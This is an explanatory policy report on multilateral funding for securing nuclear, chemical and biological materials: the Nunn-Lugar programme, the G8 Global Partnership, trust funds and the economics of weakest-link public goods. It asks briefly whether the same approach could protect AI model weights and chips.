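# Multilateral funding for securing dangerous materials and technologies, and whether it could work for AI

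## What securing dangerous materials means, and how shared funding for it began

Since the early 1990s, some governments have paid to guard, remove or destroy dangerous weapons materials in other countries, and to keep scientists who know how to use these materials employed in peaceful work. Specialists call this threat reduction. The government or body that pays is the donor, and the state or facility where the work happens is the recipient. The Group of Eight (G8) industrial countries founded the largest such arrangement, the Global Partnership, in 2002. Its, rather long, full name adds "Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction". It has no connection with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. Russia is no longer part of the G8, which is now the G7, and the Partnership has grown to 31 members. Canada's summit negotiator, Termorshuizen (2025), in *Global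 Partnership Working Group*, valued the Partnership's projects at more than $26 billion.

Advanced artificial intelligence raises the question of whether governments could protect other dangerous assets in the same way, such as the files that make up a powerful AI model or the chips that run it. Answering it requires first understanding what donors paid for in the original case and why they funded it together.

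### The materials, and five ways of securing them

CBRN materials are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials that can cause mass harm. The most important nuclear ones are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making them is the hardest step in building a bomb, and a thief who steals some can skip it. Someone could scatter radiological materials to contaminate a place, though they cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Biological materials are pathogens and toxins. A thief may need only a small sample of a live pathogen, because they can grow more. Chemical materials include nerve agents, such as sarin, and their ingredients.

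In practice, "securing" covers five kinds of work. Counting comes first, because nobody can notice a theft from a store unless its contents have been recorded. In Syria, the record has been incomplete. Davenport (2026), in *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership*, reported that Partnership members have supported the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, in identifying stocks that Syria did not declare.

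Guarding means fences, alarms, locks and people who check who goes in. By May 2012, an American programme had upgraded physical security at 24 nuclear weapons storage sites, according to Akbulut's *The G8 Global Partnership* (2013). Guarding now covers computers too. When the Global Partnership's members revised its *Principles & Guidelines* in 2025, they put cyber protection alongside physical protection.

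Every extra site needs its own fence and guards, which is the argument for moving material to fewer places. The best-known removal took place in 1994 at the Ulba plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) recounts that the plant held more than half a ton of weapons-grade uranium left over from an abandoned Soviet submarine project. A team packed the uranium into drums and took it out of the country.

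Destroying or converting material goes further than guarding it, because guards must be paid every year for as long as the material exists. Technicians can "downblend" highly enriched uranium, for example, diluting it until it is too weak for a bomb but still useful as reactor fuel. Akbulut gives a total of 400 metric tons downblended by December 2011. Donors can also help stop the production of new material. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for the US Congress, described how the US Energy Department helped Russia close its last plutonium-producing reactors by replacing them with fossil-fuel plants.

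These measures can't secure what people know, so donors have also tried to redirect experts, mostly by paying them to do other work. The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, founded in 1993, gives former weapons scientists grants for civilian research in fields such as medicine, agriculture and energy. It has supported nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press's *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists*. Later programmes also dealt with people who still worked with dangerous materials. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* mentions training for laboratory staff in international security standards and checks on personnel against the "insider threat", meaning theft or sabotage by someone with authorised access.

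Border detectors and export controls form a further layer, for material that has already left its site. The Partnership pays for those as well.

### The Soviet collapse and the Nunn-Lugar programme

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup against the Soviet leadership. It failed, but by the end of the year the Soviet Union had broken up and its nuclear arsenal was spread across several new countries. A CIA list from September 1991, which Blanton and Savranskaya published 25 years later, showed 3,429 strategic (long-range) warheads outside Russia. That December, Dick Cheney, then US Secretary of Defense, said on television that if the Soviets had at least 25,000 nuclear weapons and kept control of 99 per cent of them, 250 would still be outside their control.

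The fissile material was in some ways less secure than the warheads. An American embassy explained in a November 1994 cable that Soviet nuclear security had relied on secret-police restrictions across the whole of society and on isolating the materials and the specialists. Individual plants lacked the protection that an American site would have had. This arrangement could work while the state watched everyone's movements, but once it stopped, many plants had little other protection, and the embassy wrote of "holes in the fence".

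In July 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister told President Yeltsin that staff at the two main weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, had not received that month's salaries. Two years later the chairman of a parliamentary subcommittee warned that falling incomes were driving nuclear specialists to desperation and endangering the safety of the arsenal. Western governments feared that some of them would sell what they knew to Iran, North Korea or a terrorist group.

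In November 1991, Congress passed an amendment proposed by two US senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar (Woolf, 2006, *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*). President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. The law let the Defense Department transfer up to $400 million to help move, store, safeguard and destroy Soviet weapons. *The Nunn-Lugar program*, a later defence of the scheme, lists its first aims as speeding up existing arms control agreements and gathering the scattered weapons in Russia under proper protection. Over the following decade, the work expanded to include chemical weapons, pathogens, export controls and jobs for scientists.

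The programme was delayed at first because American officials had to negotiate with their Russian counterparts about an arsenal that the two sides had spent forty years hiding from each other. In July 1992, *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the programme had no shortage of funds and that most of the $400 million had not yet been assigned to specific projects.

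The Russians also had doubts. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, head of the foreign intelligence service, wrote to Yeltsin that the Americans intended to inventory all of Russia's nuclear weapons to bring them under US control. He thought some agreements with Washington could benefit both sides, but suggested approaching European countries as an alternative. So one argument for having several donors, that help from many countries looks less like a takeover by one, came from the recipient ten years before the G8 took up the idea.

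None of Cheney's 250 warheads went missing, and Blanton and Savranskaya give Nunn-Lugar much of the credit. They may be right, but Cheney's figure is a poor baseline for judging the programme. He was illustrating what a one per cent failure would mean, and had not estimated how many weapons would leak if nobody helped.

### Kananaskis, June 2002

Other rich countries also contributed in the 1990s, but far less than the United States. The European Union had a technical aid programme for the former Soviet states that dealt mainly with nuclear safety, and the G7 leaders met Yeltsin in Moscow in 1996 for a summit on the same subject. According to Butler's *G8 10 Plus 10 Over 10*, the United States had contributed $7 billion since 1992 and the rest of the G7 less than $1 billion. Washington had asked its allies for more from the start. Members of Congress grew impatient as the annual bill rose,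 and by 2002 Russia was visibly richer than it had been after its 1998 financial crisis.

The idea of sharing the cost was about ten years old when al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. Until then, an ally could see loose Soviet material as unfinished business between the old superpowers and leave the Americans to pay. The attacks gave every ally a reason to contribute. In the hands of a group that was willing to kill thousands of civilians and hard to deter with threats of retaliation, the material could endanger any large city. The G8 leaders also had a personal reason for concern, because al-Qaeda had planned to fly an aircraft into the palace in Genoa where the leaders held their summit seven weeks before the attacks, according to Kirton (2025) in *Looking Back at Canada's 2002 G8 Kananaskis Summit*.

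The G8 leaders next met in June 2002 at Kananaskis, Alberta. Jean Chrétien, the Canadian prime minister and host, wanted the summit to focus on African poverty, but on 27 June the leaders also announced the Global Partnership. Their statement began with the attacks of September 2001 (G8, 2002). They promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for projects, initially in Russia, and named four priorities: destroying chemical weapons, dismantling retired nuclear submarines, disposing of fissile material and employing former weapons scientists. The United States was to provide half the money and the other members the rest, so officials called the plan "10 plus 10 over 10". Each donor would choose and run its own projects under agreements with the recipient, rather than pay into a common fund.

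In return for the funding, President Putin agreed to give the new donors the privileges that American programmes already had, including entry to the sites where they were paying for work. This meant letting people from former enemy states into places the Russian government had long kept top secret.

Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials* treats the September 2001 attacks as a catalyst for a partnership that grew out of earlier post-Cold War programmes, and the funding pattern supports that reading. Akbulut points out that the United States could count spending it had already planned, so the deal may have cost Washington nothing extra. The new commitments had to come mostly from the other members, whose governments American officials had been pressing since 1992 with little success. Congress's complaints and Russia's recovery help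 explain why Washington wanted the deal, but they explain less well why the allies now agreed to it.

The priorities only loosely matched the argument about terrorism. Russia's top priorities were chemical weapons and submarines, while some donors were more interested in guarding nuclear material and warheads, as one would expect of governments mainly worried about theft. The Nordic countries, which were not yet members, cared about submarines rusting in Arctic waters. The broad list gave each government something it was willing to pay for, which probably mattered more to the founders than a strict ranking of dangers.

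It began slowly. Butler notes that by the end of October 2002, nobody had asked the director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran much of the Nunn-Lugar work, to help coordinate the American part.

### Other bodies that hold or spend the money

Several other institutions work in the same field, and some of them manage money that Global Partnership members provide.

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the Nuclear Security Fund, to which states contribute voluntarily so that the agency can help others protect nuclear and radioactive material.
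- The OPCW keeps trust funds for particular tasks, among them its work on Syria's chemical weapons.
- The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development manages funds from many donors for nuclear safety and clean-up, including the one that built the new cover over the wrecked reactor at Chernobyl.
- The International Science and Technology Center, formerly in Moscow and now in Kazakhstan, was set up to give weapons scientists civilian work, and according to ISTC (2026) it joined the Global Partnership's meetings in Paris in February 2026.
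- The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine does similar work from Kyiv, but President Trump ordered the United States to leave it in January 2026, in a memorandum that appears as the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).
- The 1540 Committee of the UN Security Council follows how states carry out Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and it passes requests for help to possible donors.

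### Timeline of the Global Partnership

- 2002: The G8 leaders launch the Partnership at Kananaskis for ten years, with Russia as both a member and the first recipient.
- 2011: At Deauville, in France, the leaders extend it with no end date, as the Arms Control Association's *The Global Partnership on WMD* reports, and direct it at CBRN materials and expertise worldwide.
- 2014: The other members suspend Russia from the G8 after it annexes Crimea. Biological security moves up the Partnership's agenda.
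- 2022: Russia invades the rest of Ukraine and attacks the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, whose safety becomes a central concern for the members.
- 2025: Under Canada's presidency the members update the founding principles and adopt a strategy on technologies relevant to weapons of mass destruction, artificial intelligence among them. Canada also creates a unit to keep work going between presidencies, according to the Global Partnership, which engages Chatham House for its first independent evaluation.
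- 2026: France takes over the presidency. The Global Partnership (2026) gives its aims as firmer governance, new members and more publicity for the work.

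## Why one country pays for another's security

A country that pays for alarms at a foreign laboratory lowers the chance that somebody will steal dangerous material there and use it against that country's people. Every other country gets the same reduction in risk, whether or not it paid. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because one country's benefit leaves no less for the others and nobody can exclude the countries that gave nothing. A government can tax everyone at home to fund a public good. As the economist Scott Barrett explains in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), no world government can tax states, so the supply of international public goods depends on what each country is willing to do.

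Countries do supply some public goods voluntarily, and hardly supply others at all. Much depends on how their separate efforts combine.

### Three ways that efforts combine

Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it could also be the largest single contribution, or the smallest.

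- **Total effort.** The amount is the sum of all contributions. Cutting greenhouse gases works this way, because a tonne avoided in one country counts for as much as a tonne avoided in another.
- **Best single effort.** The amount is the largest contribution. A private American foundation paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, and the whole world has used them since.
- **Weakest link.** The amount is the smallest contribution. Smallpox eradication required every country to eliminate the disease, since a single country where the virus survived could have reinfected the others.

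Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, divides global public goods along the same lines.

Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary contributions fall short least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-effort rule. When protection depends on total effort, a country that does less still benefits from everyone else's work. Under the weakest-link rule, other countries' work can't make up for a cut by the weakest country, so that country lowers its own protection by doing less. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same ordering when people played the three versions in a laboratory.

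That is encouraging only where all countries can afford roughly the same effort. In a weakest-link arrangement, a rich country gains nothing by spending more on its own security than the poorest country spends on its own. If it wants more protection, it has to raise the poorest country's effort, and the obvious way to do that is to pay for it.

Securing dangerous materials fits the weakest-link description only roughly. Cornes (2007) treats the pure weakest link as the extreme case of "weaker-link" goods, for which the least effort matters most but the others also count. Sandler (2023), an economist who has long studied collective action between states, lists eight rules for how separate efforts combine. Which rule applies to a set of uranium stores depends on how thieves behave.

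### The arithmetic of theft

Suppose that several sites hold dangerous material, and that site *i* has a chance *p*<sub>i</sub> of losing some to a thief in a given year. If what happens at one site has no bearing on the others, the chance of at least one theft is

P = 1 − Π(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)

The symbol Π means "multiply together". Each term in the brackets is the chance that one site gets through the year safely. The product of these terms is the chance that all the sites do, and 1 minus that product is the chance that at least one does not.

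If three sites have a 1%, 1% and 20% chance of theft, the chance that none occurs is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.784, so the chance of at least one theft is about 21.6%. A donor that halves the risk at one of the 1% sites lowers this total to about 21.2%. Halving the risk at the 20% site instead lowers it to about 11.8%.

The result is close to the sum of 1, 1 and 20, which is 22. So if thefts are independent, security behaves almost like a total-effort good. The bad site deserves attention because it accounts for most of the total, and probably also because a first fence improves security more cheaply than a fifth.

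Thieves, however, can choose which site to target. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) criticised earlier models that gave each site a fixed probability of theft, so that the danger grew with the number of sites. He assumed instead that a few groups make a few attempts. His formula has the same form as the one above, but it multiplies over attempts rather than sites. Under that assumption, adding another well-guarded store need not add much risk, because thieves would not choose it.

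In the simplest version, one thief knows how well each site is guarded and makes a single attempt, at the worst-guarded one. The percentages now stand for the chance that an attempt at each site would succeed, and the overall risk is the highest of them.

| | Independent thefts | One thief who picks the weakest site |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 21.6% | 20% |
| Halve the risk at a 1% site | 21.2% | 20% |
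| Halve the risk at the 20% site | 11.8% | 10% |

Spending on a well-guarded site now does nothing to reduce the danger. But fixing only the worst site also achieves little if another is almost as bad. If a fourth site had a risk of 18%, perfect security at the 20% site would lower the danger only to 18%, because the thief would go to the fourth site instead. A donor has to secure all the badly guarded sites before it gets most of the benefit.

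Real thieves fall somewhere between the two columns. Bunn thought the weakest sites account for most of the risk, because thieves are more likely both to choose them and to succeed there. He also noted that attackers know little about a site's defences, especially those against dishonest staff, until they have someone inside. He could find no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site from outside to steal material, even though some research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Either very few groups were looking or they were poor at finding weak sites, and both possibilities are reasons for caution about the right-hand column. The choice of target would matter at least as much for something a thief can copy, such as a model's weights, because one copy is enough.

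### The case for paying

Whichever column is nearer the truth, most of the danger comes from badly guarded sites, and those may be in someone else's country. That alone does not justify sending money. The argument for donor funding has four premises:

1. The harm from a theft crosses borders.
2. The holder spends less on security than the danger to everyone would justify.
3. A donor can change that.
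4. Doing so costs the donor less than getting the same protection at home.

The evidence that stolen material travels comes from few cases but is fairly clear. In *Beyond Crises*, Bunn lists 15 documented cases of deliberate theft or smuggling of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Five involved less than a gram, but he includes them because smugglers often claim a small amount is a sample from a larger stock. Nickolas Roth, in the Belfer Center's *A Response to Critics of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2014), adds that enough material for a bomb would fit easily in a truck. The premise is strongest for bomb material and contagious pathogens, and weaker for a corroding submarine, which mainly endangers the countries around it.

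Holders of dangerous materials underinvest in security partly because they count only their own losses. Barrett argues that each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit from preventing a bioterrorist attack and cannot rely on others to prevent one, so it will tend to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccine. Poverty can also cause underinvestment, as it did in Russia when the weapons laboratories could not pay their staff. By 2014 Russia could afford better security, as Roth acknowledges, but it did not want to spend money on some measures that Washington thought important. Holders still care about security to some degree. According to Bunn, terrorist teams scouted Russian warhead stores in 2001, and Moscow had its own reasons to worry.

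Economists have worked most on the premise that a donor can change the holder's behaviour, and their starting point was discouraging. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, set out a "neutrality" result for total-effort goods. If both countries already contribute and the donor gives the recipient money, the recipient raises its contribution by exactly that amount and the donor cuts its own by the same amount, so the total doesn't change and neither country is better off. The result doesn't hold under the weakest-link rule, because money for the poorer country raises the minimum contribution. The donor also gains if the extra protection is worth more to it than what it gave up.

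*Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) gives formulas that can be applied to a simple example. Suppose a rich country has 8 units of wealth and a poor one has 2, and each is willing to spend up to half its wealth on security. The poor country spends 1. The rich country matches that, because anything more would be wasted, and keeps 7. Now suppose the rich country first gives the poor one 1.33 units. The poor country then has 3.33 and spends half of it, 1.67, on security. The rich country matches this and is left with 5. The paper's measure of welfare is, in this case, the square root of the product of consumption and security, and for the rich country it rises from 2.65 to 2.89. The rich country therefore has a selfish reason to give the grant, even though the poor country spends half of it on other things.

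With these preferences, a rich country benefits from giving to a poor one only if the poor country holds less than a third of their combined wealth. Above that share, the poor country already does enough on its own that helping it costs the donor more than the help is worth to the donor.

Lei and colleagues then tested the theory on 140 students in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In theory, it should have made no difference whether the richer player gave the other money or contributed directly to the other's side of the public good. But direct contributions worked better when the gap in wealth was large, and money worked better when it was small. When richer players could choose, they preferred direct contributions in either case, sometimes against their own interest. Students playing for about twenty dollars are weak evidence about governments, but threat reduction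 donors have also mostly contributed directly, supplying fences, detectors and dismantling work rather than cash.

The last premise, about cost, rests on the difficulty of finding stolen material. Guards have to watch one building, but searchers have to check every truck and warehouse where the material might be. Roth put American spending on nuclear security work with Russia at about $100 million a year, less than the price of one F-35 fighter. Bunn put the cost of a terrorist nuclear attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1% chance per decade implies an expected loss of $4 billion a year. His own worked example gave a 29% chance per decade, but he chose the inputs for illustration and noted that informed estimates ranged from 1% to 50%. Such figures can show that modest spending is reasonable, but not how much danger a given fence removes, and a government that paid for the fence would still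 need border checks at home.

### Free-riding among donors

Hirshleifer's encouraging result about weakest links applies to the countries that hold the material. Donors have much worse incentives, because once one of them has paid to secure a site, all of them are safer, and a second donor's money for the same upgrade adds nothing. Securing another country's site is therefore close to a best-effort good, the kind that people are most tempted to leave to others. This is roughly what happened before 2002, when the United States paid for most of the work and its allies contributed little.

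If a project costs less than it is worth to a single country, that country gains by funding all of it, whatever the others do. But governments do not always act on this incentive. The smallpox campaign needed some $98 million in outside help over roughly a decade, less than the United States alone saved each year afterwards (about $150 million), yet voluntary contributions only trickled in. Barrett's chapter attributes this less to free-riding than to governments not understanding how much they stood to gain. If he is right, a convincing estimate of the benefits may raise more money than an appeal to fairness.

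Donors can also agree on shares in advance. People hold back partly out of greed and partly out of fear of being the only one to pay, and an agreed scale addresses the fear. The fund that helps poorer countries stop using ozone-destroying chemicals collected $1.6 billion under a treaty, and non-payment was not a serious problem. UN peacekeeping also has an agreed scale, but the United States withheld money and negotiated its share down. The Global Partnership's "10 plus 10" formula was a looser version of this approach, with no penalty for members that paid late or too little.

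### How aid can change what the recipient does

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the cost. Here, the worry is that a holder will neglect its own security to attract aid, or stop paying for it once aid arrives.

The model of Lei and colleagues shows how this could happen. When the recipient is poor enough and the donor gives equipment rather than cash, the recipient does best by contributing nothing. Suppose the poor country with 2 units persuades the donor that it has only 1.5. The donor then provides all of the security in both countries, and the recipient gains by keeping its full 2 units for other purposes. The donor's welfare is 2.83, slightly below the 2.89 it could have had but above the 2.65 it would have had by giving nothing. In this example, moral hazard reduces the donor's benefit from giving aid, but the donor is still better off giving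 it.

Governments have two other reasons not to neglect security in order to attract aid. Thieves might use unguarded material to attack the country that held it. Aid also brings foreigners into secret sites, which Russia's intelligence chief considered a serious drawback in 1992, and few security ministries would let their sites decay to invite that. Neither reason does much to prevent a milder problem, in which a government accepts new equipment and then never finds the money to maintain it.

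Another worry is that aid is fungible, meaning that it can replace the recipient's own spending. A donor who pays for locks may free the recipient to spend its own money on missiles. Critics raised this about Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014, and the Belfer Center article gives two replies. First, Washington was paying for upgrades that Moscow would not have bought. Roth compares this to a friend paying for you to see a film you never meant to see, which leaves you with no more cash than before. Second, the sums were too small to matter. Of about $100 million a year, $25 million went to American laboratories and about $75 million to the Russian programmes, while Russia spent nearly $70 billion on its armed forces in 2012.

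The reply about small sums shows only that the aid could not have paid for much of an arsenal. If Russia would have bought the locks anyway, the donor spent $75 million and got no extra security. The film comparison, if accurate, answers both complaints.

The value of outside funding depends on additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the money. Additionality is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the recipient would have spent without the donor. Seeking high additionality also conflicts with limiting moral hazard. Donor money adds the most where a government would have spent little on a security system itself, but there is also less reason to expect such a government to maintain the system later. A donor can ask the recipient to share the cost as a sign of commitment, but a recipient that readily agrees may be one that would have paid in full.

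Some critics asked whether the money would do more good in another country. Roth called this a false choice, arguing that no promising effort should wait for lack of funds. That is a fair answer if there is enough money for every effort. With a fixed budget, donors have to decide where the money would do the most good, and the order in which they secure sites matters a great deal if thieves look for the weakest one.

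### Paying, obliging or threatening

A state worried about how well another secures dangerous materials or technologies can offer money, try to bind the other state to a rule, or threaten to penalize neglect. The choice depends first on whether the other state is unable to act or unwilling. Threats do not help a government that cannot pay its guards. If a government can afford security but prefers to spend its money elsewhere, aid may do little unless the donor can tie it to work that would not otherwise take place.

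An alternative to paying states to secure nuclear material is to oblige them to do it. An article in The Moscow Times (2014) called for common standards that would hold every state to account, because governments were setting their own nuclear security rules and answering to nobody for them. Such rules apply to rich holders as well as poor ones and cost other states little, but they work best where outsiders can check compliance. In an example from Barrett's chapter, limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea failed for decades because nobody could monitor them. In the 1970s governments instead required separate tanks for ballast water, which officials could check in port, and compliance became almost complete. Outsiders have no similar routine opportunity to inspect a weapons laboratory. Paying for work inside one gives the donor a reason to visit, and so provides some of the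 access needed to check compliance with a rule.

To work, a threat has to be severe enough to change the holder's mind and credible, meaning that the countries making it would be better off carrying it out. Barrett argues that harsher penalties are usually less credible because they do more harm to the countries that impose them. Cutting off trade with Russia, for instance, would have put at risk commerce worth far more to both sides than the security programme. Threats also tend to end the cooperation that lets foreigners see the sites, and military threats are hardly an option against a state with nuclear weapons.

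In practice governments combine the three. Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty faced the threat of trade restrictions, and after 1990 poorer members also received money for the extra cost of complying, so joining left them no worse off. For weapons materials, the obligation comes from UN Security Council Resolution 1540. *The Future Role of the G-8 Global Partnership*, which Jenkins (2010) wrote as the US State Department's coordinator for threat reduction, described the Partnership as a way to help states meet that obligation. The combination suits a government that accepts the rule but lacks the money or skill to carry it out. A government that rejects the rule can also refuse the money, and the donor can then only offer more money.

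## Ways of pooling money, and what has been spent

The Global Partnership still has no common account, and each member spends its own money. Some donors have pooled money by paying into another government's project or into a fund that an international body manages. In a few cases a treaty fixes how much each member must pay.

These arrangements differ in who holds the money, who decides how to spend it, who bears the loss if the work goes wrong, and how quickly pledges are paid.

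| | Who holds the money | Who decides | Who carries the risk | How fast money moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated spending | Each donor | Each donor, after talking to the others | Each donor, for its own projects | Quickly if the donor already has an agreement with the recipient, otherwise slowly |
| Delegated contribution | The donor that manages the project | Both donors, in a written agreement | The contributor can lose its money, and the manager has to deal with contractors and the recipient | Quickly, because the manager's agreement already exists |
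| Trust fund | An international body | That body, within the donors' conditions | All the donors, who may have to pay more if costs rise | Unevenly, because income varies from year to year |
| Treaty fund with assessed shares | An international body | A committee of member states | All the members | Slowly until the treaty is in force, then regularly |

### Coordinated spending

Coordinated spending requires the least agreement between governments. According to the Global Partnership's *How We Work*, members meet twice a year as a working group, led by the country that holds the G7 presidency, to review progress and discuss where they could act. No member can commit another's money. The Global Partnership Working Group's *Global Partnership Review* (2007) described this arrangement as a strength, because members could follow national priorities or focus on work they were good at, and nobody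 had to pay for a permanent bureaucracy.

The route from pledge to payment therefore depends on the donor. The UK government's *Counter Proliferation Programme guidance 2025 to 2026* (2024) sets out the British one for a programme that mostly supports research, training and diplomacy:

1. An organisation that wanted to carry out a project sent in a proposal and a detailed budget by 16 February 2025. It had to explain how the work would produce the intended result and how it would measure that.
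2. A board of officials from the foreign, defence and energy ministries chose among the bids, giving priority to projects of about £100,000 to £300,000. Applicants were to hear by 14 April.
3. The Foreign Office checked the risks of working with the organisation and then signed a funding agreement. It paid only for costs that arose after the signature.
4. The organisation updated its spending forecasts every month and reported on progress every quarter. It had to finish all the work by 31 March 2026, the end of the British financial year.

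A successful applicant therefore had less than a year to sign the agreement and complete the project. That is long enough for a training course but not for a storage building. The working group had concluded in 2007 that projects need reliable long-term planning and predictable payments, which a one-year rule makes difficult. Britain also funds some work over longer periods. In the Global Partnership Working Group's *GPWG Annual Project Report (2018)*, it listed a separate nuclear and radiological security programme that spent about £7 million a year over several years.

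The same report describes how several donors divided the work at a Nigerian research reactor that ran on highly enriched uranium. Britain paid, through the IAEA, to return the uranium to the country that had supplied it. Other members paid to improve security and to convert the reactor to a fuel that is no use for a bomb, and the conversion was complete in November 2018. Each government could tell its own parliament exactly what it had bought. But the parts depended on one another, since an operator will not readily give up its fuel until the reactor can run on something else. If one donor had been late, the others would have had to wait, and nobody had the authority to make the late donor hurry.

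### Delegated contributions at Shchuch'ye

A donor usually needs a legal agreement on matters such as access and tax before it can work inside a recipient's site, and negotiating one can take years. Canada found a way around this at Shchuch'ye, in Russia's Kurgan region, where Russia stored about 1.9 million artillery shells filled with nerve agents. With foreign help, Russia was building a plant there to destroy the shells, and it needed an 18-kilometre railway to carry them from the depot to the plant.

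The Government of Canada's *UK and Canada Cooperate to Assist Russia in Destroying Chemical Weapons* (2003) describes how Canada funded part of the project through Britain. Canada had pledged up to C$1 billion to the Global Partnership but had not yet concluded its own agreement with Russia. Britain already had a treaty with Russia, and its Ministry of Defence had completed the plant's water supply in spring 2003 for about £2 million. On 19 November, the British and Canadian ambassadors signed a memorandum in Moscow under which Canada would provide about C$33 million (£15 million) for the railway. The Ministry of Defence would manage the money as part of its own programme, under the British treaty, and Britain's main contractor, Bechtel, would do the work.

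A second memorandum followed in January 2005. Canada began with C$10 million for other infrastructure and planned to add more over the next two years. Britain would spend the money on equipment for the plant's second main destruction building, according to the Government of Canada's *Signature of U.K.-Canada MOU* (2005). Paying in stages limited how much Canada could lose if the work stalled.

The arrangement was even more useful to small donors. The Czech Republic gave about £45,000 towards an electricity substation, as 4ni's *Czechs assist MoD in destroying Russian chemical weaponry* reported. Britain, Norway, the EU and the Czechs shared the electricity project's total cost of about £8 million. It would make little sense to negotiate a treaty and hire a project manager to spend £45,000. By the time Ireland joined, Britain was planning further work at the plant with money from seven other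 countries. DefenceTalk's *Ireland Contributes to the Destruction of Russia's Cold War Legacy WMD* reports that countries worked through Britain so that donors did not each need their own managers and contracts, and the Russian authorities had only one foreign partner to deal with for all this work.

In return, the contributors gave up control. Bechtel worked for Britain, so if work on the railway had run late, Canada would have had to complain to the British government. British officials had to handle disputes over money that was not theirs. The arrangement also made eight countries' contributions depend on relations between Britain and Russia, and a serious quarrel between the two could have stopped all the work.

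The projects that Britain managed were also of little use without the main plant, which was mostly an American project. The United States had contributed more than $1 billion to it by the time it opened in 2009, according to The Moscow Times' *Facility to Destroy Chemical Weapons Opens*. If Congress had stopped paying before then, the railway that Canada paid for would have served an unfinished plant.

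### Trust funds

In a trust fund, donors pay an international body, which either runs the projects itself or passes the money to someone who does. The IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund works this way.

The agency relies on voluntary money partly because governments have held down its regular budget, to which all its members must contribute. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) describe a policy of "zero nominal growth", under which the budget did not rise with inflation and so bought less each year, even though the agency had more members and harder inspections. Some governments insisted on this limit, which saved them money on the shared work, and then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital.

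The EU's latest grant for the IAEA's nuclear security work shows how such funding works. On 19 February 2024 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, approved €7.2 million over 36 months to help countries strengthen nuclear security, assist Ukraine, and encourage women to work in the field. According to the *Implementation Progress Report* (2025) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, €1.12 million was for Ukraine, including support for keeping IAEA staff at the country's nuclear sites. The IAEA combined the grant with other donors' money in a programme that runs until 2027. The agency pays for the staff, courses and equipment, then reports to the EU on what it has done. This was the EU's ninth such grant since 2003, bringing the total to €67 million.

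The fund had 38 donors in 2024, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025*. They were the EU, 16 non-governmental organisations and 21 countries, including the United States, China and Pakistan. Russia had contributed in 2023. China, Pakistan and Russia are all outside the Global Partnership, so the fund can collect money from governments that would be unlikely to run a project together.

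Donors attach conditions to most of what they give. In 2024 the agency received €3.9 million that it could use anywhere in its nuclear security programme, which was 9% of all contributions. Donors earmarked the other 91% for particular purposes. One recent Canadian contribution, listed in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, was for work on small reactors, the transport of radioactive material and cybersecurity. Sweden, by contrast, gave the fund SEK 2 million (€190,000) without conditions in 2018. The 2024 figures imply a total income of roughly €43 million, compared with about €25 million in 2023, although some of the 2024 money was for spending in later years.

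Earmarking reassures donors because a minister can show voters what their money bought, and a government can keep its money away from activities it opposes. But the agency ended 2024 with €67 million in reserve, about twice what it had spent that year, and still could not pay for some activities that its member states had called priorities. It had offered these activities to donors and was waiting for one of them to agree. Much of the reserve was meant for work in 2025, and the conditions on existing contributions prevented the agency from spending any of it on the unfunded activities. When donors earmark nine-tenths of their money, a trust fund works much like a set of delegated contributions with a single manager.

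Planning is also hard for the agency. It set aside €94 million for spending from the fund in 2020, €20 million in 2022, €48 million in 2023 and €28 million in 2024. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped most courses and visits, it spent only 16% of the total. Money in a trust fund is available sooner than money that a parliament has yet to approve, but it isn't necessarily spent sooner.

Earmarking caused less trouble at Chernobyl, where all the donors were paying for the same thing. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development set up the Chernobyl Shelter Fund in 1997, at the G7's request, to make the wrecked reactor safe and put a new cover over it. Donors paid into the bank's account, and an assembly of contributors oversaw the spending. The bank gave grants to the site's Ukrainian operator, which hired the builders under the bank's purchasing rules.

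The main risk at Chernobyl was rising costs. Under the first plan, the work would cost about $758 million, but the expected total had risen to more than €2 billion by the time engineers slid the finished arch over the reactor in November 2016. An agreement to share costs does not limit them, and donors who have paid for half a structure cannot easily refuse to pay for the rest. The bank now runs a successor, the International Chernobyl Cooperation Account. Its contributors' assembly met twice in 2024, with the IAEA taking part.

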